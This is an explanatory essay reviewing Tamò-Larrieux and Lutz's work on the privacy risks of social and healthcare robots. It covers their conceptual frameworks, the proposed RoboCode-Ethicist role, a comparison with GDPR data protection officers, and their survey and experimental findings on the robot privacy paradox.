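# Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and Christoph Lutz on the privacy risks of social and healthcare robots

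## How social and healthcare robots collect personal data

A social robot is a physical, partly autonomous machine that interacts with people, often through speech or displays of emotion. Companies sell them as companions, toys and household helpers. Healthcare robots, which are closely related, monitor patients, assist them or give them therapy, at home or in a care institution. These machines carry cameras, microphones and other sensors. Many move around on their own, and a growing number send what they record to computers elsewhere. The people around them may therefore lose some control over their rooms, conversations and personal information.

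Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, a legal scholar who previously published as Aurelia Tamò, and Christoph Lutz, a communication researcher, have worked on this problem together since 2015. They began with *RoboCode-Ethicists* (2015), a conceptual paper about the duties of engineers. They presented *Privacy and Healthcare Robots* (2016) at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, and reworked that analysis for a book chapter, *Communicating with robots* (2018). They then studied public attitudes through a survey in *The robot privacy paradox* (2020) and an experiment in 2021. They also wrote a handbook overview, *How Social Robots Affect Privacy*, with the legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga.

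### What counts as a social robot

The 2015 paper starts from the roboticist George Bekey's definition of a robot as a machine in the physical world that "senses, thinks, and acts". Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux object to "thinks", a word Bekey himself marked as doubtful, because the dictionary definition they quote is to have a belief or an opinion. They leave open whether only humans can think. In their account, a robot's sensors take in information, its software processes that information and weighs the possible reactions by rules that programmers set beforehand, and its motors or speakers carry out the result. They therefore replace Bekey's formula with "sense-process-weigh-act" and emphasize RoboCode, their word for the software that determines what a robot senses, stores and does.

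A car with cameras senses the road, but its driver does the acting, so the car does not fit the formula. A self-driving car goes through the whole sequence and counts as a robot. A software bot does not count because it has no physical body.

Part of this account is out of date, because when a robot's behaviour comes from a model trained on data, no programmer wrote the rule for selecting one reaction over another. But people still chose the sensors, the storage and the training, and those choices matter most for privacy.

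Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux take their definition of "social" from Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and law, who requires that a social robot communicate with people on an emotional level. Paro, a robotic seal used in therapy, and Pleo, a toy dinosaur, both do this. Industrial robots, by contrast, repeat specific commands and deal mainly with machines and things. Since privacy concerns relations among people, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux expect industrial robots to threaten it less. That seems right as a rule of thumb, although a factory robot with a camera also films the worker beside it.

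### Kinds of privacy and sources of risk

Physical privacy is freedom from unwanted entry into one's rooms, personal space and belongings. A care robot on wheels can violate it by rolling into a bedroom while the patient is asleep, even if the robot stores no data. Informational privacy is control over who obtains and uses information about a person. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux imagine a robot that looks after one patient and also records other people nearby, including children, without their knowledge. A visiting child would not have agreed to the monitoring, even if the patient had.

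In the 2016 paper, social privacy means control over one's interactions with others and how close they come. People tend to treat talking machines like people, so a lonely patient may tell a robot a secret. The robot's designers may never have considered what it should do with that information.

These categories come from older privacy research, which has a fourth category, psychological privacy, meaning control over what enters and leaves one's thoughts and feelings. Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz leave it out, which is odd, because the patient's secret seems to belong there at least as much as under social privacy. They do acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a burglar who takes personal belongings violates both physical and informational privacy. In their later surveys, "social" refers more narrowly to threats to a person's information from another individual, while "institutional"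 refers to threats from an organisation such as the manufacturer.

Both early papers build on the work of the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who in 2012 identified three privacy risks of robots: surveillance, access and social bonding. Drones can film people without being noticed, and a security service could install tracking software in a harmless-looking care robot. People who suspect they are being watched may give up lawful activities. A home robot also has access to rooms and daily routines that no website operator sees. Social bonding encourages people to confide in the robot, and its constant company leaves them less solitude. These risks reinforce one another, since a patient who has grown fond of a robot has less reason to keep it out of the bedroom.

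Some evidence suggests that bonding with a robot affects behaviour. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite a 2015 comparison by Mann and colleagues in which patients smiled more at a robot than at a tablet computer, talked with it for longer and followed its health instructions more readily. Confiding in a robot also depends on trust, though it is a different behaviour from following instructions.

In 2015 Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux added two risks, which they acknowledge were familiar from debates about big data and the Internet of Things. Under "acclimatization", they argue that users stop noticing background data collection. The computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote in 1991 that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear", and Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux expect robots to become part of daily routine as mobile phones have. Consent then gives people little protection. A robot's owner may have to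 accept terms from the manufacturer, the software provider, a remote operator and the leasing company, and doing so soon becomes a habit.

The other addition is the black box problem, which is that users do not understand how software processes their data. They may know that the robot has a camera but not that an algorithm combines its pictures with other records to draw conclusions about them. Some of those conclusions will be false, and some may lead to discrimination. Habit makes this worse because people rarely ask about processing they no longer notice.

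The 2015 paper contains no data showing that robot users are this ignorant. Some support comes from interviews that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in *Understanding Users' Perception of Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011). The interviews were about Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks in a university office building. Its human-like shape led people to judge its senses by human ones, and so to underestimate what it could record. Some worried that it might record them by accident as it passed or while it dealt with someone else. This preliminary study of a single workplace robot supports the view that people misjudge a robot's sensors, but it bears less on the later processing, which is the harder half of the black box problem.

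### When the same data flow is proper and when it is not

A robot has to record some data to notice that a patient has missed a pill. To judge which collection is wrong, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is intact as long as information flows according to the norms of its setting. Norms of appropriateness govern what information belongs in the setting, and norms of distribution govern who may receive it and how. For example, a patient's diagnosis may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

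Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz compare what information is appropriate to share in a household and in medical care. Household members tell each other a great deal, including their religious beliefs, sexual orientation and emotional secrets, so a household robot may converse about such things. In medical care, they argue, the appropriate information is narrower (blood pressure, weight, age, marital status) and flows mostly one way. A conversation about faith that was harmless at home could therefore count as a breach of privacy if a medical robot started it.

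This contrast is too simple, because medicine restricts how information is used and who can receive it more than what it is about. Doctors ask about sex, drinking and despair every day, and patients answer because confidentiality protects what they reveal. The robots that Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz examined a year later also give care inside people's homes, where both sets of norms apply at once. One of their examples is Furo-i Home, a wheeled robot with a tablet for a face, which could help a child with homework and remind an elderly person to take medicine. If its microphone picks up a remark about a fall during a dinner conversation, contextual integrity gives the designer no obvious way to decide whether that remark belongs to the family or to the medical file.

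In the thesis *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* (2024), Coggins argues that robot ethicists generally equate privacy with the appropriate distribution of information and so overlook other kinds of harm. For example, a robot that rolls into a bedroom and stores nothing distributes no information, but it can still intrude. The 2015 paper, which deals mainly with informational privacy, is open to this criticism. The 2016 paper is less so, since it brings back physical privacy because robots move and act. In their handbook overview, Lutz and colleagues similarly criticize the field for still putting data protection ahead of the physical, psychological and social sides of privacy.

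### The healthcare robot in its network

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux chose healthcare for the 2016 paper because they regard it as a "worst case scenario," with extremely sensitive information and many users who are old or severely ill. Studying a worst case is a sensible way to find dangers, but it doesn't show how common they are. Healthcare also has protections that a playroom lacks, such as professional secrecy and staff who may notice problems.

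Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz use actor-network theory (ANT), which the sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the mid-1980s. ANT describes people, objects and ideas in the same terms, as participants that shape one another. In Latour's best-known example, a person who picks up a gun becomes a gunman, a combination able to do what neither the person nor the gun would have done alone. In ANT, "network" is a tool for description and doesn't refer to computer or social networks.

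Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux look at six groups of participants: patients and their families, robots, doctors and nurses, insurers, pharmaceutical companies, and cloud software. They include the software because of cloud robotics, in which a robot sends its data to remote computers for processing. Those computers can handle far more data than the robot could alone, and they let robots share what they have learned. But recordings from a patient's bedroom also leave the house this way, and intruders may then access them or companies may find new uses for them. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux still think it is not feasible to keep robots offline.

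In the analysis, an *actant* is anything that affects what happens, whether a nurse, a camera or an idea such as patients' rights. *Translation* occurs when participants with different interests form an alliance and change one another. *Punctualization* means seeing a bundle of parts as one thing, as people do with a phone until it breaks. Patients likewise see a care robot as a single helper, although it consists of cameras, microphones, motors, chips and remote software.

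The fourth term, *obligatory passage point*, comes from Callon's study of scallop fishing, where it meant a position that every party had to go through to get what it wanted. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux use it more loosely, for a critical moment when the participants must adjust to one another or the network fails. One of their main examples, common standards for data processing, fits Callon's meaning well. The other is the outcry over talking Barbie dolls that listened to children's private conversations, after which the manufacturer reconsidered the toy's functions. This example fits less well because the outcry was an event rather than a position.

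Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz give the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants to advertise through the robot, with promotions based on the patient's routines. To do this, the company needs either the engineers' cooperation or a software update that adds its script to the robot.

Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz stop at these coalitions, but their terms also apply to a further case. Suppose the robot logs meals, pulse and missed pills so that a nurse can help. The robot sends the log to the cloud, where the company's script reads it and picks a good moment for a recommendation. The manufacturer gains revenue, the company gains an audience, and the robot's purpose shifts from reminding patients about medicine to selling it, which is translation. Punctualization helps the advertiser, because a patient who perceives one helper hears the advertisement in the same voice as the doctor's reminder and cannot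 easily tell them apart. An insurer that pays for the drugs would have its own reasons to object or to join in. If a rule required the patient's separate consent before any outside script could run, it would be an obligatory passage point in Callon's sense, since the company could reach the patient only by satisfying it.

### How well the method holds up

ANT traces the route of the data in this example but does not explain why the advertisement is wrong. Contextual integrity does, because information a patient gave for care has ended up in marketing. Critics have long made this kind of complaint about ANT. Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello object that it produces neither objective insights nor advice on how to improve matters, and the historian Simon Schaffer is sceptical that things have agency.

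Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux mention both objections near the end of the 2016 paper but answer neither directly. Their closest answer is an earlier passage on the lessons of ANT, where they argue that one has to know who depends on whom before balancing anyone's interests. They add that a map of the network helps identify what to ask, such as how much patients and nurses are willing to delegate and which data trigger which actions. This is a fair but modest defence of description, and some of ANT's own proponents claim no more for the approach. Farías, Blok and Roberts, in *Some elements of the ANT paradigm(s)*, call it "neither a theory nor a method" and prefer to describe it as a sensitivity with an open stock of concepts. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux recommend interviewing patients, analysing manuals and code, and observing robots in use, but they did none of this themselves.

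Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz take a middle position on agency. They argue that robots do not destroy privacy along a fixed and predictable course, but are not neutral tools either, because designers build values into them. A reader can accept both points without granting that a robot is an agent. The handbook *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics* lists the agency of non-humans among the most disputed parts of actor-network theory (ANT), and some scholars doubt that the notion contributes anything. Raya Jones, in *What makes a robot 'social'?* (2017), observes that ANT prompts people to attribute agency even to mundane artefacts. This is a problem for the 2016 paper, which uses "agency" in two senses. In ANT's sense, even a gun or an instruction manual can be an actant, so the label does not set robots apart. The paper also uses the word for robots' ability to move and act with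 some independence, which is the distinctive feature behind its privacy concerns.

Latour concludes from the example of the gun that the actants must share responsibility. This is hard to apply in practice because no court can fine a robot, and blaming the machine lets a manufacturer or a hospital escape that blame. Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz's own argument for the duties of engineers also depends on responsibility staying with people.

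Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's example of a privacy breach is also doubtful. A healthcare robot accidentally destroys a patient's diary. The patient grows suspicious, examines the grasping mechanism in the robot's hands and perhaps breaks open the casing, and so comes to see a set of parts instead of a single helper. They conclude that privacy breaches can trigger this kind of scrutiny. But nobody has read the diary or obtained information from it. One could say that the robot violated the patient's physical privacy by interfering with a personal belonging. But then the breach is handling the diary without permission, which would be just as serious if the robot had put it back undamaged. Destroying the diary is damage to property, as crushing a vase would be.

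A patient would notice a crushed diary. The larger problem is that the patient would not notice if a robot photographed the diary's pages and sent them to the cloud. Many privacy breaches go unnoticed in this way until someone with technical knowledge finds them. Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz's earlier points about acclimatization and the black box explain why that person will seldom be the patient.

The 2018 chapter appeared in *Human-Machine Communication*, a collection edited by the communication scholar Andrea Guzman. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux still use ANT, but they organize the privacy analysis around three issues instead of kinds of privacy: the robot's mobility and access to private spaces, social bonding, and its access to data together with the black box problem. The black box, which the 2016 paper mentioned only briefly, is central again, while surveillance has no heading of its own. This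 order is better because it begins with features of the machine, which a designer can alter, and avoids sorting cases into overlapping categories. The chapter also adds a part on human-machine communication, the field that treats exchanges between people and machines as communication in their own right, and a separate section on the shortcomings of ANT.

*Towards a Sociology of Healthcare Robots* (Robins, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on social robots in care and cites neither Latour nor Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux. Its main idea is mutual labour, in which robots can spare care workers back pain, while staff and patients keep fragile, unfinished robots running. The 2016 paper presents doctors and nurses mostly as people who hand over tasks, so it overlooks this maintenance, although whoever resets or repairs a robot may also have access to its recordings.

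Robins and colleagues also put more emphasis on the commercial use of data. They argue that care robots turn the patient's body into data that institutions can trade, and that the categories in those data then shape both the care patients receive and how they understand themselves. They want institutions to ensure that the data benefit patients and do not merely serve commercial gain, the sort of demand that critics find lacking in ANT. They are less specific about who trades the data, so the 2016 list of insurers, drug companies and cloud services would be more useful to a regulator deciding where to look.

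Robins and colleagues have a clearer position on agency. They adopt the sociologist Andrew Pickering's view that material things have agency without intention. In this view, devices and people are alike only in that each helps shape what the other does. With that definition, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux could still have treated the robot as a participant that alters a patient's privacy, while attributing intention, and the blame that goes with it, to the people who build, sell and run the machine.

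## Why engineers should answer for a robot's privacy

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux focused first on engineers among the people who build, sell and run robots. In *RoboCode-Ethicists*, a paper they presented at the Web Science conference in Oxford in June 2015, they ask why someone who builds a robot should care about its users' privacy. They conclude that engineers should consider privacy while writing the software, and propose a new kind of expert to help them.

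### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs through several chapters, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users mostly cannot see what a robot collects or understand what its software does with the data.
2. Their consent therefore gives them little protection.
3. Software determines in advance what a robot can do.
4. Privacy is a human right.
5. So engineers should consider privacy when they write the software.

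The claim about users' ignorance comes from the acclimatization and black box problems. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux add that the weight of consent depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian gives it a lot of weight, because people can benefit from what they agree to. They argue that on views based on human rights or dignity, an invasion of privacy stays wrong even if the person consented. That seems too strong for human rights, since a patient who lets a nurse into the bedroom gives up some privacy without being violated. Their point about ignorance is enough by itself, because agreeing to something one does not understand counts for little on any of these views.

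The premise about software comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that computer code regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. A law forbids an act and punishes it afterwards, whereas code can make the act impossible. If a care robot has no function for sending audio out of the house, nobody can use it to do so unless someone updates the software. Engineers who write such code are in effect making rules for other people. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux think this raises questions about engineers' accountability and about who else should have a say in the design.

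They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights for the human right to privacy. This right has the weakest link to engineers, because the documents mainly address states, and a state could protect privacy by regulating manufacturers without asking anything of individual programmers. The argument therefore also needs Lessig's premise that engineers control what the robot does, though in a company that control may belong to a manager.

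Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux also vary in how strongly they state their conclusion. They call it reasonable to ask for privacy protection, and shortly afterwards write that it "should prevail" even if that means reworking the core of the software. Their premises support the milder claim. To show that privacy should prevail over detecting a patient's fall, for example, they would need a further argument about how to weigh the two.

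### "Make it work" and "respect privacy"

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux use two kinds of rationality described by the sociologist Max Weber to explain why engineers tend to leave privacy out. Instrumental rationality means choosing whatever best serves a goal. Value rationality means keeping to a principle even when doing so has drawbacks, as when an environmentalist takes public transport to work although the trip takes twice as long.

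Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz sum up the engineer's rationality as "make it work". An engineer weighs benefits, such as sparing people dull or dangerous tasks, against development time, materials and possible malfunctions. Privacy rarely enters this calculation because the harm from a breach is hard to quantify and because engineers tend to see privacy as someone else's job. The regulator's rationality is "respect privacy". A regulator starts from the right to privacy and asks whether the robot should do the task in that way at all.

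*Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) summarizes engineers' reasons for ignoring privacy, which the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich had collected, partly in a 2003 study with Lahlou. Some engineers thought privacy was not necessary yet because they were only building prototypes, while others thought firewalls already took care of it. Some found the problem too abstract or did not feel morally responsible. Others said privacy was not one of their deliverables, so their organisations had given them no time for it. Unlike the other reasons, this last one describes a decision by the employer.

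Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux connect the engineer's rationality to consequentialism and the regulator's to duty-based ethics. Consequentialism judges an action by its results. In the version they cite, the right action maximizes ∑ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure it gives person i and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. Duty-based ethics judges the action itself by maxims. One maxim they suggest is that a robot may never publish sensitive information about a user involuntarily and in the wrong context.

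Matching engineers with consequentialism is not very convincing. Consequentialism counts the effects of an action on everyone, so a visiting child whom the robot records counts as much as the patient does. An engineer who leaves the child out has misapplied the theory. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux criticize the engineer's approach for ignoring negative externalities, meaning harms to outsiders, and a consequentialist would make the same criticism. Their example is that engineers who improved data processing also made mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency possible. The clash may therefore be shallower than they suggest, since engineers could take privacy seriously by counting harms they now omit, without adopting a different moral theory.

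### Would regulating a robot's software fail?

The strongest opposition in the paper comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, in a 2014 *Guardian* article (reference 23). Doctorow argues that a robot drill differs from an ordinary drill only in having a computer to operate it. He predicts that rules about how to manufacture that computer would fail, just as two decades of copyright mandates failed to stop copying. The alternative is to outlaw harmful uses, as the law forbids stabbing people but allows knives, and to rely on code reviews and thorough user tests.

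Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux present this as part of a wider view that technology is neutral until someone uses it. They associate that view with the social construction of technology, a school of sociology. This association is odd because the school's scholars study how social groups shape the design of technology. Doctorow's point also does not depend on neutrality, because a rule can be futile even if the device it covers reflects its designers' values.

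Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz cite Simson Garfinkel against the view that technology is neutral. He calls it a "comforting idea" that is wrong, since devices that protect privacy are harder and often more expensive to build than ones that destroy it. They also use the philosopher Philip Brey's notion of built-in consequences, such as a spectacle case protecting glasses no matter who owns it. A care robot has many built-in consequences, and some conflict, because it improves a patient's quality of life but can invade the patient's privacy just by being there.

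This is a good reply on neutrality, but it doesn't answer the charge of futility. One answer is that copyright rules had to work against millions of owners who wanted to copy things on their own machines, whereas few patients want to remove the privacy protection from their own care robot. The manufacturer has more motive to do so, and a regulator can inspect and fine a company far more easily than it can police private homes. Doctorow's objection is stronger where the owner is the threat, as when someone modifies a household robot to spy on a partner.

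Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux set out their own position with an imaginary product, the RoboGun. It is a gun mounted on a vehicle with motion sensors, and once a homeowner switches it on, it detects intruders and shoots them. Should a state ban its manufacture, including the code? They expect regulators and duty-based ethicists to answer yes, and consequentialists and believers in neutrality to answer no. (A consequentialist might well favour a ban too, after thinking about the teenager who comes home late.)

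Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz take a middle position: the law should deal with technologies that do extreme harm, and industry-wide agreements, rigorous testing, scenario analysis and code reviews should deal with ambiguous ones. This is sensible as far as it goes, but they give no test for what counts as extreme when the harm is to privacy. A gun is an easy case. It is less clear how they would classify a toy that secretly streamed a child's conversations to advertisers, since it would kill nobody. Most social robots would presumably count as ambiguous, so protection would depend largely on an industry that the paper has just described as indifferent to privacy.

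### What a RoboCode-Ethicist would do

The RoboCode-Ethicist, an expert trained in the technical, legal and social aspects of robotics, is meant to bring the two sides together. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux model the role on the "algorithmist", a reviewer of big-data analyses that Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier proposed in 2013. The expert's tasks would include monitoring developers' work, evaluating how the robot processes data and how pervasively it collects them, examining the bonds people form with it, and checking whether anyone had considered privacy before the first prototype.

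The expert would also advise on conflicts between users and designers. The paper's example is how long to keep data and whether to reuse it. Suppose engineers want to keep a year of bedroom recordings to improve speech recognition, but the patient wants them deleted by morning. An ethicist who understands the software could ask whether the engineers need those recordings or could use a few hours of speech from paid volunteers instead, which a lawyer might not know to ask and an engineer might see no reason to ask.

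Such translation is needed. One senior engineer told Bednar and colleagues that explaining things to a company lawyer, and learning the regulations from her, had been "a nightmare". In *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2022), Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 16 privacy professionals and found that companies already had "Go-Betweens", people in hybrid roles who turn legal demands into technical ones.

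Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux take several principles from Riek and Howard's *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*. Riek and Howard agree that the burden of managing risk shifts to practitioners where consent fails, but they do not want people to see ethics as a separate expertise or to think that ethicists should tell engineers what they may do. Engineers at a company with a RoboCode-Ethicist on call could easily fall into this way of thinking and treat privacy as the ethicist's problem.

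An experiment by Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, comes close to testing the idea. Thirty professional developers worked on a health app. Three of their tasks had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law: deleting a user's account, letting doctors search past treatments, and sending out advertisements. Ten developers heard nothing about privacy, ten received instructions to protect it, and ten received those instructions plus a privacy expert they could reach by chat. Of 30 possible solutions per group, one fully complied in the first group, three in the second and seven in the third.

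That is some improvement, but groups of ten are too small to show that the expert caused it. A more informative result is that only four of the ten developers with an expert made contact. Developers often feared being a burden, and most of those who did write wanted confirmation rather than guidance. Lack of knowledge was also not the only obstacle. In interviews, ten of the 30 participants mentioned that a deleted user's data must also disappear from the backups, but only two of them had acted on it. A RoboCode-Ethicist who monitors the work would not have to wait for questions, but somebody would have to grant them access to the code and to meetings.

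### Who appoints the expert, and who decides

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux call the ethicists "independent individuals or entities" but do not explain who would appoint or pay them. If the manufacturer pays, the ethicist has a reason to be lenient. If the state pays, the ethicist starts to look like an inspector, and engineers may be less open. The paper describes a consulting role and mentions no power to stop a product, so a company could hear the advice about the bedroom recordings and keep them anyway. Privacy engineers, who already act as mediators, face the same limit. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025) reviews research that found employers' priorities often confine them to securing basic legal compliance.

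Bednar and colleagues report a survey of 124 engineers in which 52 percent said they lacked the autonomy to build in privacy controls, and 38 percent worked for employers whose privacy norms were unclear or negative. Only 26 percent thought they lacked the knowledge. Some did seem indifferent, as 37 percent dismissed responsibility for privacy. The sample came from the mailing list of a research-oriented conference, so ordinary programmers may know less and have even less freedom.

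Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026), in *From Regulation to Engineering*, surveyed 156 US developers in 2020 and also found that the workplace matters. Developers who saw the GDPR as important tended to report that their employers took privacy seriously. Those who reported this tended to have more favourable attitudes to privacy, and developers with such attitudes tended to use more protective practices. A single survey cannot establish causation, and the law's perceived importance was also directly linked to practice. Still, these results make it hard to place the duty mainly on individual engineers. Engineers can reasonably be expected to notice and report a problem, but employers should answer for whether anyone has the time and authority to fix it. Riek and Howard's code is better on this point because its "practitioners" include product managers and marketers.

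Regulators may not represent users well either. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux admit that they give the regulator "a somewhat ideal-typical user interest" to sharpen the contrast. They also note that regulators must balance privacy against innovation and economic growth, and their surveillance example involves a government agency. An ethicist who mediates only between engineers and regulators could therefore miss what users want. One remedy is to ask them, as in the workshops behind *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025). There, researchers and people from groups that robotics development tends to leave out arrived at four questions for roboticists to answer in writing before deployment, including who owns the robot and its data.

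### The data protection officer as a precedent

EU law has since created a similar role on a large scale. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, requires a data protection officer in some organisations, including public authorities and those whose core business involves monitoring people or using health data on a large scale. The organisation appoints the officer and must provide resources, involve the officer early, and let the officer report to top management. It may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The officer monitors and advises but, like the RoboCode-Ethicist, has no veto.

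The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, examined how this works in practice in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), drawing on investigations by 25 authorities. In the median country, about 14 percent of respondents reported that their officer received instructions, and in eight countries more than 20 percent did. Of the officers with a budget, a median of 47 percent managed it themselves. Most respondents were the organisations, which have little reason to report their own interference. Independence is evidently hard to secure even with detailed legal rules, and Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux give no detail beyond the word "independent".

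Their proposal is broader in other ways. A data protection officer deals with personal data, so physical privacy is largely outside the job. The duty to appoint one falls on organisations that process data, so it may not cover a manufacturer that sells a robot but never receives its recordings. A RoboCode-Ethicist would examine the robot and how attached people become to it. It would make sense to combine this wider remit with the officer's legal protections.

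Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux acknowledge that the paper has no data of its own, severely simplifies the ethical theories, and ignores how attitudes to robots and privacy differ between cultures. They knew of no representative survey of people's privacy concerns about robots, so they cite a 2014 US survey in which 91 percent agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information. They suspect that robots would cause at least as much concern, and suggest turning Calo's three risks into survey questions to find out.

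## Whether privacy concerns change people's willingness to use a robot

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux ran such a survey in June 2016 and published it in 2020 as *The robot privacy paradox*. Many respondents worried about privacy, but they were about as willing to use a robot as everyone else. However, in a December 2018 experiment, which the researchers reported in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (2021), people were clearly less willing to use a robot after reading that it handled their data badly. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies addressed different questions.

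### The privacy paradox and the privacy calculus

The privacy paradox is a mismatch between people's attitudes to privacy and their behaviour. Many social media users, for example, report strong concerns but still disclose sensitive information and do little to protect it. Researchers disagree about how common this is. In 2017, Baruh and colleagues pooled 166 studies with more than 75,000 participants and found a small but significant link between concern and behaviour, although the paradox seemed to hold for social network sites.

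The usual explanation is the privacy calculus, which Dinev and Hart set out in 2006. On this view, people weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and use it if the benefits are greater, so worried people can use a service without contradicting themselves. Suppose willingness is roughly *aB* − *cR*, where *B* and *R* are the benefit and risk a person expects, and *a* and *c* are positive weights. If two people expect the same benefit, the more worried one should still be less willing.

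Strictly, the privacy paradox is about behaviour. Few people had ever used a social robot, so Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux measured intentions instead. Their "robot privacy paradox" is the finding that stated worries do not predict the intention to use a robot. They later defended measuring intentions by citing Baruh and colleagues, who found that privacy concern had similar effects on people's intention to use online services and their actual use. But concern affected what people intended to share more than what they did share.

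### The 2016 survey

The respondents were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main analysis included 480 of the 501 who started the survey. They were 34 years old on average and about half had at least a bachelor's degree, so they do not represent the US public. Most were unfamiliar with social robots, so the survey opened with pictures of such robots beside a teenager, a woman, children and an elderly person.

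Respondents rated their concern about specific risks from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). Institutional privacy worried them most, averaging 3.72, with almost identical ratings for poor data protection and the sale of data. Concern about social privacy averaged 3.17, ranging from 2.93 for stalking to 3.53 for hacking, and concern about physical privacy averaged 2.22. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux warn that some questions describe more extreme risks than others, which may explain part of the gap. A company selling one's data sounds worse than a robot asking personal questions, which received the lowest rating (1.90).

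They used structural equation modelling to test whether concern affected intention. This method treats each attitude as a hidden quantity that several survey questions measure indirectly, and it estimates the links among all these quantities at once. The strength of a link, called its path coefficient, is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. They fitted one model for each of the three kinds of privacy and a fourth for overall concern.

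| Kind of concern in the model | Average concern | Concern → intention | Benefits → intention | Social influence → intention | Trust → intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 2.22 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Institutional | 3.72 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Social | 3.17 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Overall | 2.61 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The models account for 72 to 73 percent of the variation in intention to use a robot. Only the coefficients for benefits and social influence are statistically significant. Social influence here means a person's sense that friends and other important people would favour using a robot. The lack of a significant effect of privacy concerns went against Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's hypothesis that such concerns would lower intention.

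They conclude that the perceived benefits of robots override privacy concerns. However, the coefficient for concern is close to zero, as though *c* in the calculus were zero. If benefits merely outweighed concern, the coefficient would be negative, because concern would still lower the intention to use a robot among people who saw equal benefits. If the survey's questions captured benefit and risk properly, its results therefore count against the privacy calculus as much as they support the paradox.

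### What the survey questions measured

The questions on benefits may have measured comfort rather than perceived benefit. They came from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion polls, and asked how comfortable people would feel with a robot that, for example, did household chores or kept elderly people company. Someone who dislikes the idea of a camera in the house would presumably feel less comfortable, and that privacy worry would then appear in the model as a low perceived benefit.

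Comfort with robots is also close to wanting one at home, which the survey used to measure intention. Under a common statistical test, a scale should explain more of the variance in its own questions than it shares with any other scale. The benefits scale narrowly failed, explaining 60 percent of that variance and sharing 61 percent with intention. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux kept the two scales separate because they differ in theory and the excess was tiny. Their choice is defensible, but the coefficient of about 0.5 between the two may show little more than that people who feel comfortable with robots want one.

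People with more overall concern were less willing to use a robot. The squared correlation between overall concern and intention was 0.24, which makes the correlation about −0.5. The link disappeared only when the model held benefits, trust and social influence constant. However, the correlation is hard to attribute to privacy, because three of the four questions measuring overall concern were about safety or risk in general, such as whether the respondent felt unsafe near the robot.

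The three specific kinds of privacy concern hardly predicted people's intention to use a robot. Their squared correlations with intention were only 0.01 or 0.02 even before any adjustment, so the doubts about the benefits scale do not affect this result. It is the survey's best evidence for the privacy paradox.

Two other scales do not quite measure what their names suggest. The trust hypothesis was about manufacturers, but the questions were about whether robots are truthful and keep their commitments. A person can trust a robot while distrusting the company that made it, which may be why institutional concern was unrelated to trust. The physical privacy scale included damage to belongings such as furniture, which worried people more than anything else on that scale (2.56). Such damage, like the crushed diary in the 2016 paper, mainly concerns property rather than privacy.

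### The MIMO experiment

For the later study, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux described a fictional, affordable companion robot called MIMO to 292 people in the United States, again through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read the same opening paragraph about its functions, then one of two randomly assigned versions of the next two paragraphs.

In the low-risk version, MIMO had a privacy certificate, complied with US and European privacy law, had protective default settings and stored its data locally and more securely. In the high-risk version, it had no certificate, did not comply with those laws, was on by default, did additional analysis of the user's voice and had worse security.

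The descriptions changed people's concerns as intended. Institutional concern averaged 3.14 among readers of the low-risk description and 4.22 among readers of the high-risk one. Social concern rose from 2.66 to 3.89. Physical concern rose less, from 2.02 to 2.61, which makes sense because the descriptions dealt mostly with information.

The high-risk group's intention to use MIMO was 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for demographics, trust, general opinion of robots, social influence and scientific interest. The standard error was 0.11, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.87 points for the difference.

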